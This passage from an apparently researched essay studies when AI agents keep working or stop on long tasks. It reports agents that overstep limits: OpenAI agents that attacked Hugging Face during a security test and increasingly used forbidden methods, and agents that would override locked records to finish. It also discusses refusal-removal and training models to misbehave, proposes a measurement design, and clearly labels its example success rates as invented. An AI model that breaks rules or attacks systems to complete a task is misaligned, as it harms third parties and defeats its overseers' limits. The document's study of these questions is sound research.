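In both studies, persistence came from instructions and reminders, but one real incident suggests that models trained to persist can have the same problem. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a security test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to solve their assigned tasks. The test included problems that no model had solved. *Unfinished-Bench*, citing OpenAI's technical report, describes agents that were trained to persist, rarely gave up, and increasingly used forbidden methods on tasks they couldn't solve.

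### Early stops that are correct

Suppose the finance department in the pipeline example has locked one week of records for an audit. An agent that recomputes the other 23 days and reports the lock has done the right thing, but a grader that requires all 30 days would record an early stop. The test from the first section would also misclassify the stop as a dispositional failure, because the agent could have finished by overriding the lock. The test should therefore count only results reached within the rules. Likewise, the stopping rule has to count any harm done by continuing as a reason to stop.

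Training that never rewards an agent for stopping can make it continue when it should stop. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) gave agents questions that their search tool could not answer. When the tool reported this, three agents declined to answer 83.7% of the time, up from 24.4%. But Search-R1, an agent trained with rewards only for exact answers and never for "unknown", declined in less than 1% of runs. The reward is a plausible cause but perhaps not the whole explanation, because Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 also declined only 3.2% of the time after the tool's message.

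### Models trained to misbehave

Researchers sometimes train models to misbehave to study how dangerous they would be and whether safeguards catch them. Others train openly available models to stop refusing requests. Either kind of training might also remove more general forms of hesitation, such as asking for approval or stopping when a task gets hard.

If agents fail long tasks mainly because they stop too soon, making them more persistent could greatly increase what a misbehaving model can accomplish. Some safety tests would then be misleading, because a model that abandoned a harmful plan halfway through a test might complete it after a little more training or in a harness that kept it going. If agents fail mainly because they lack skill, the plan would usually fail even if the model kept going.

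Making a model more persistent could make it more dangerous even if its time horizon hardly changed. In the experiments on persistence and rules, agents did more harm without becoming more skilled, because they no longer stopped where they should have.

No published study appears to have measured a model's success on long, harmless tasks before and after training it to misbehave. The nearest evidence comes from short tests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained an OpenAI model to stop refusing unsafe requests. Its refusals fell almost to zero, and it kept its ability on tests such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* compared three models from an experiment on alignment training and found no significant difference between them on science questions or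 programming contests. Neither result shows how long the models would keep working, because a short question gives a model little opportunity to quit partway.

Removing refusals can change a model's other tendencies. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) compared two open models with versions edited to remove refusals. The models had to predict whether share prices would rise or fall, a task none of them refused. The edited versions predicted rises more often and used fewer words of doubt, but their predictions were no better. This suggests that such edits can change disposition without adding skill. However, each prediction was a single decision. The edited models were also just as consistent as the originals when asked again, so sounding less doubtful may not mean behaving differently.

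### A comparison that would measure the effect

Researchers could measure the effect without giving any model a harmful task. They would compare three versions of the same model: the original, one trained to misbehave in some narrow way unrelated to the test tasks, and one given the same amount of ordinary training. The third version is needed because any further training can change behaviour. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), for example, harmful conduct rose even in models trained on benign examples of tool use.

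All three versions would attempt the same harmless tasks, such as the pipeline repair, at several lengths and with the same budget. They could stop freely in half of the runs, and the rest would use the neutral forced continuation described earlier. Invented success rates illustrate what the results could mean:

| What the training did | Original, free to stop | Original, forced to continue | Trained to misbehave, free to stop | Trained to misbehave, forced to continue |
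|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed hesitation | 30% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Added skill | 30% | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| Removed hesitation but damaged skill | 30% | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| Had no effect, and skill was the limit | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

In the third row, the forced runs show that the model became less capable, even though success rises from 30% to 40% when the models can stop freely. Without the forced runs, that rise could look like a small gain in skill. The version with ordinary training would show whether training to misbehave caused any of these changes or whether any further training would have had the same effect.

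Some of the tasks should include a harmless rule that prevents completion, and each of these should be paired with a version without the rule. A model that stops less often on both versions has become more persistent even where it should stop. The researchers would need roughly 1,400 independent runs in each group to reliably detect a rise from 30% to 35%, but far fewer to detect a rise from 30% to 60%.

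The comparison would measure a model's general ability to carry on, but not what it would do with a harmful goal, which the original model might refuse at the start. It would also have to cover several models and training methods, since in Fafuła's experiment the same kind of edit made one model state more confidence in its predictions and the other slightly less.
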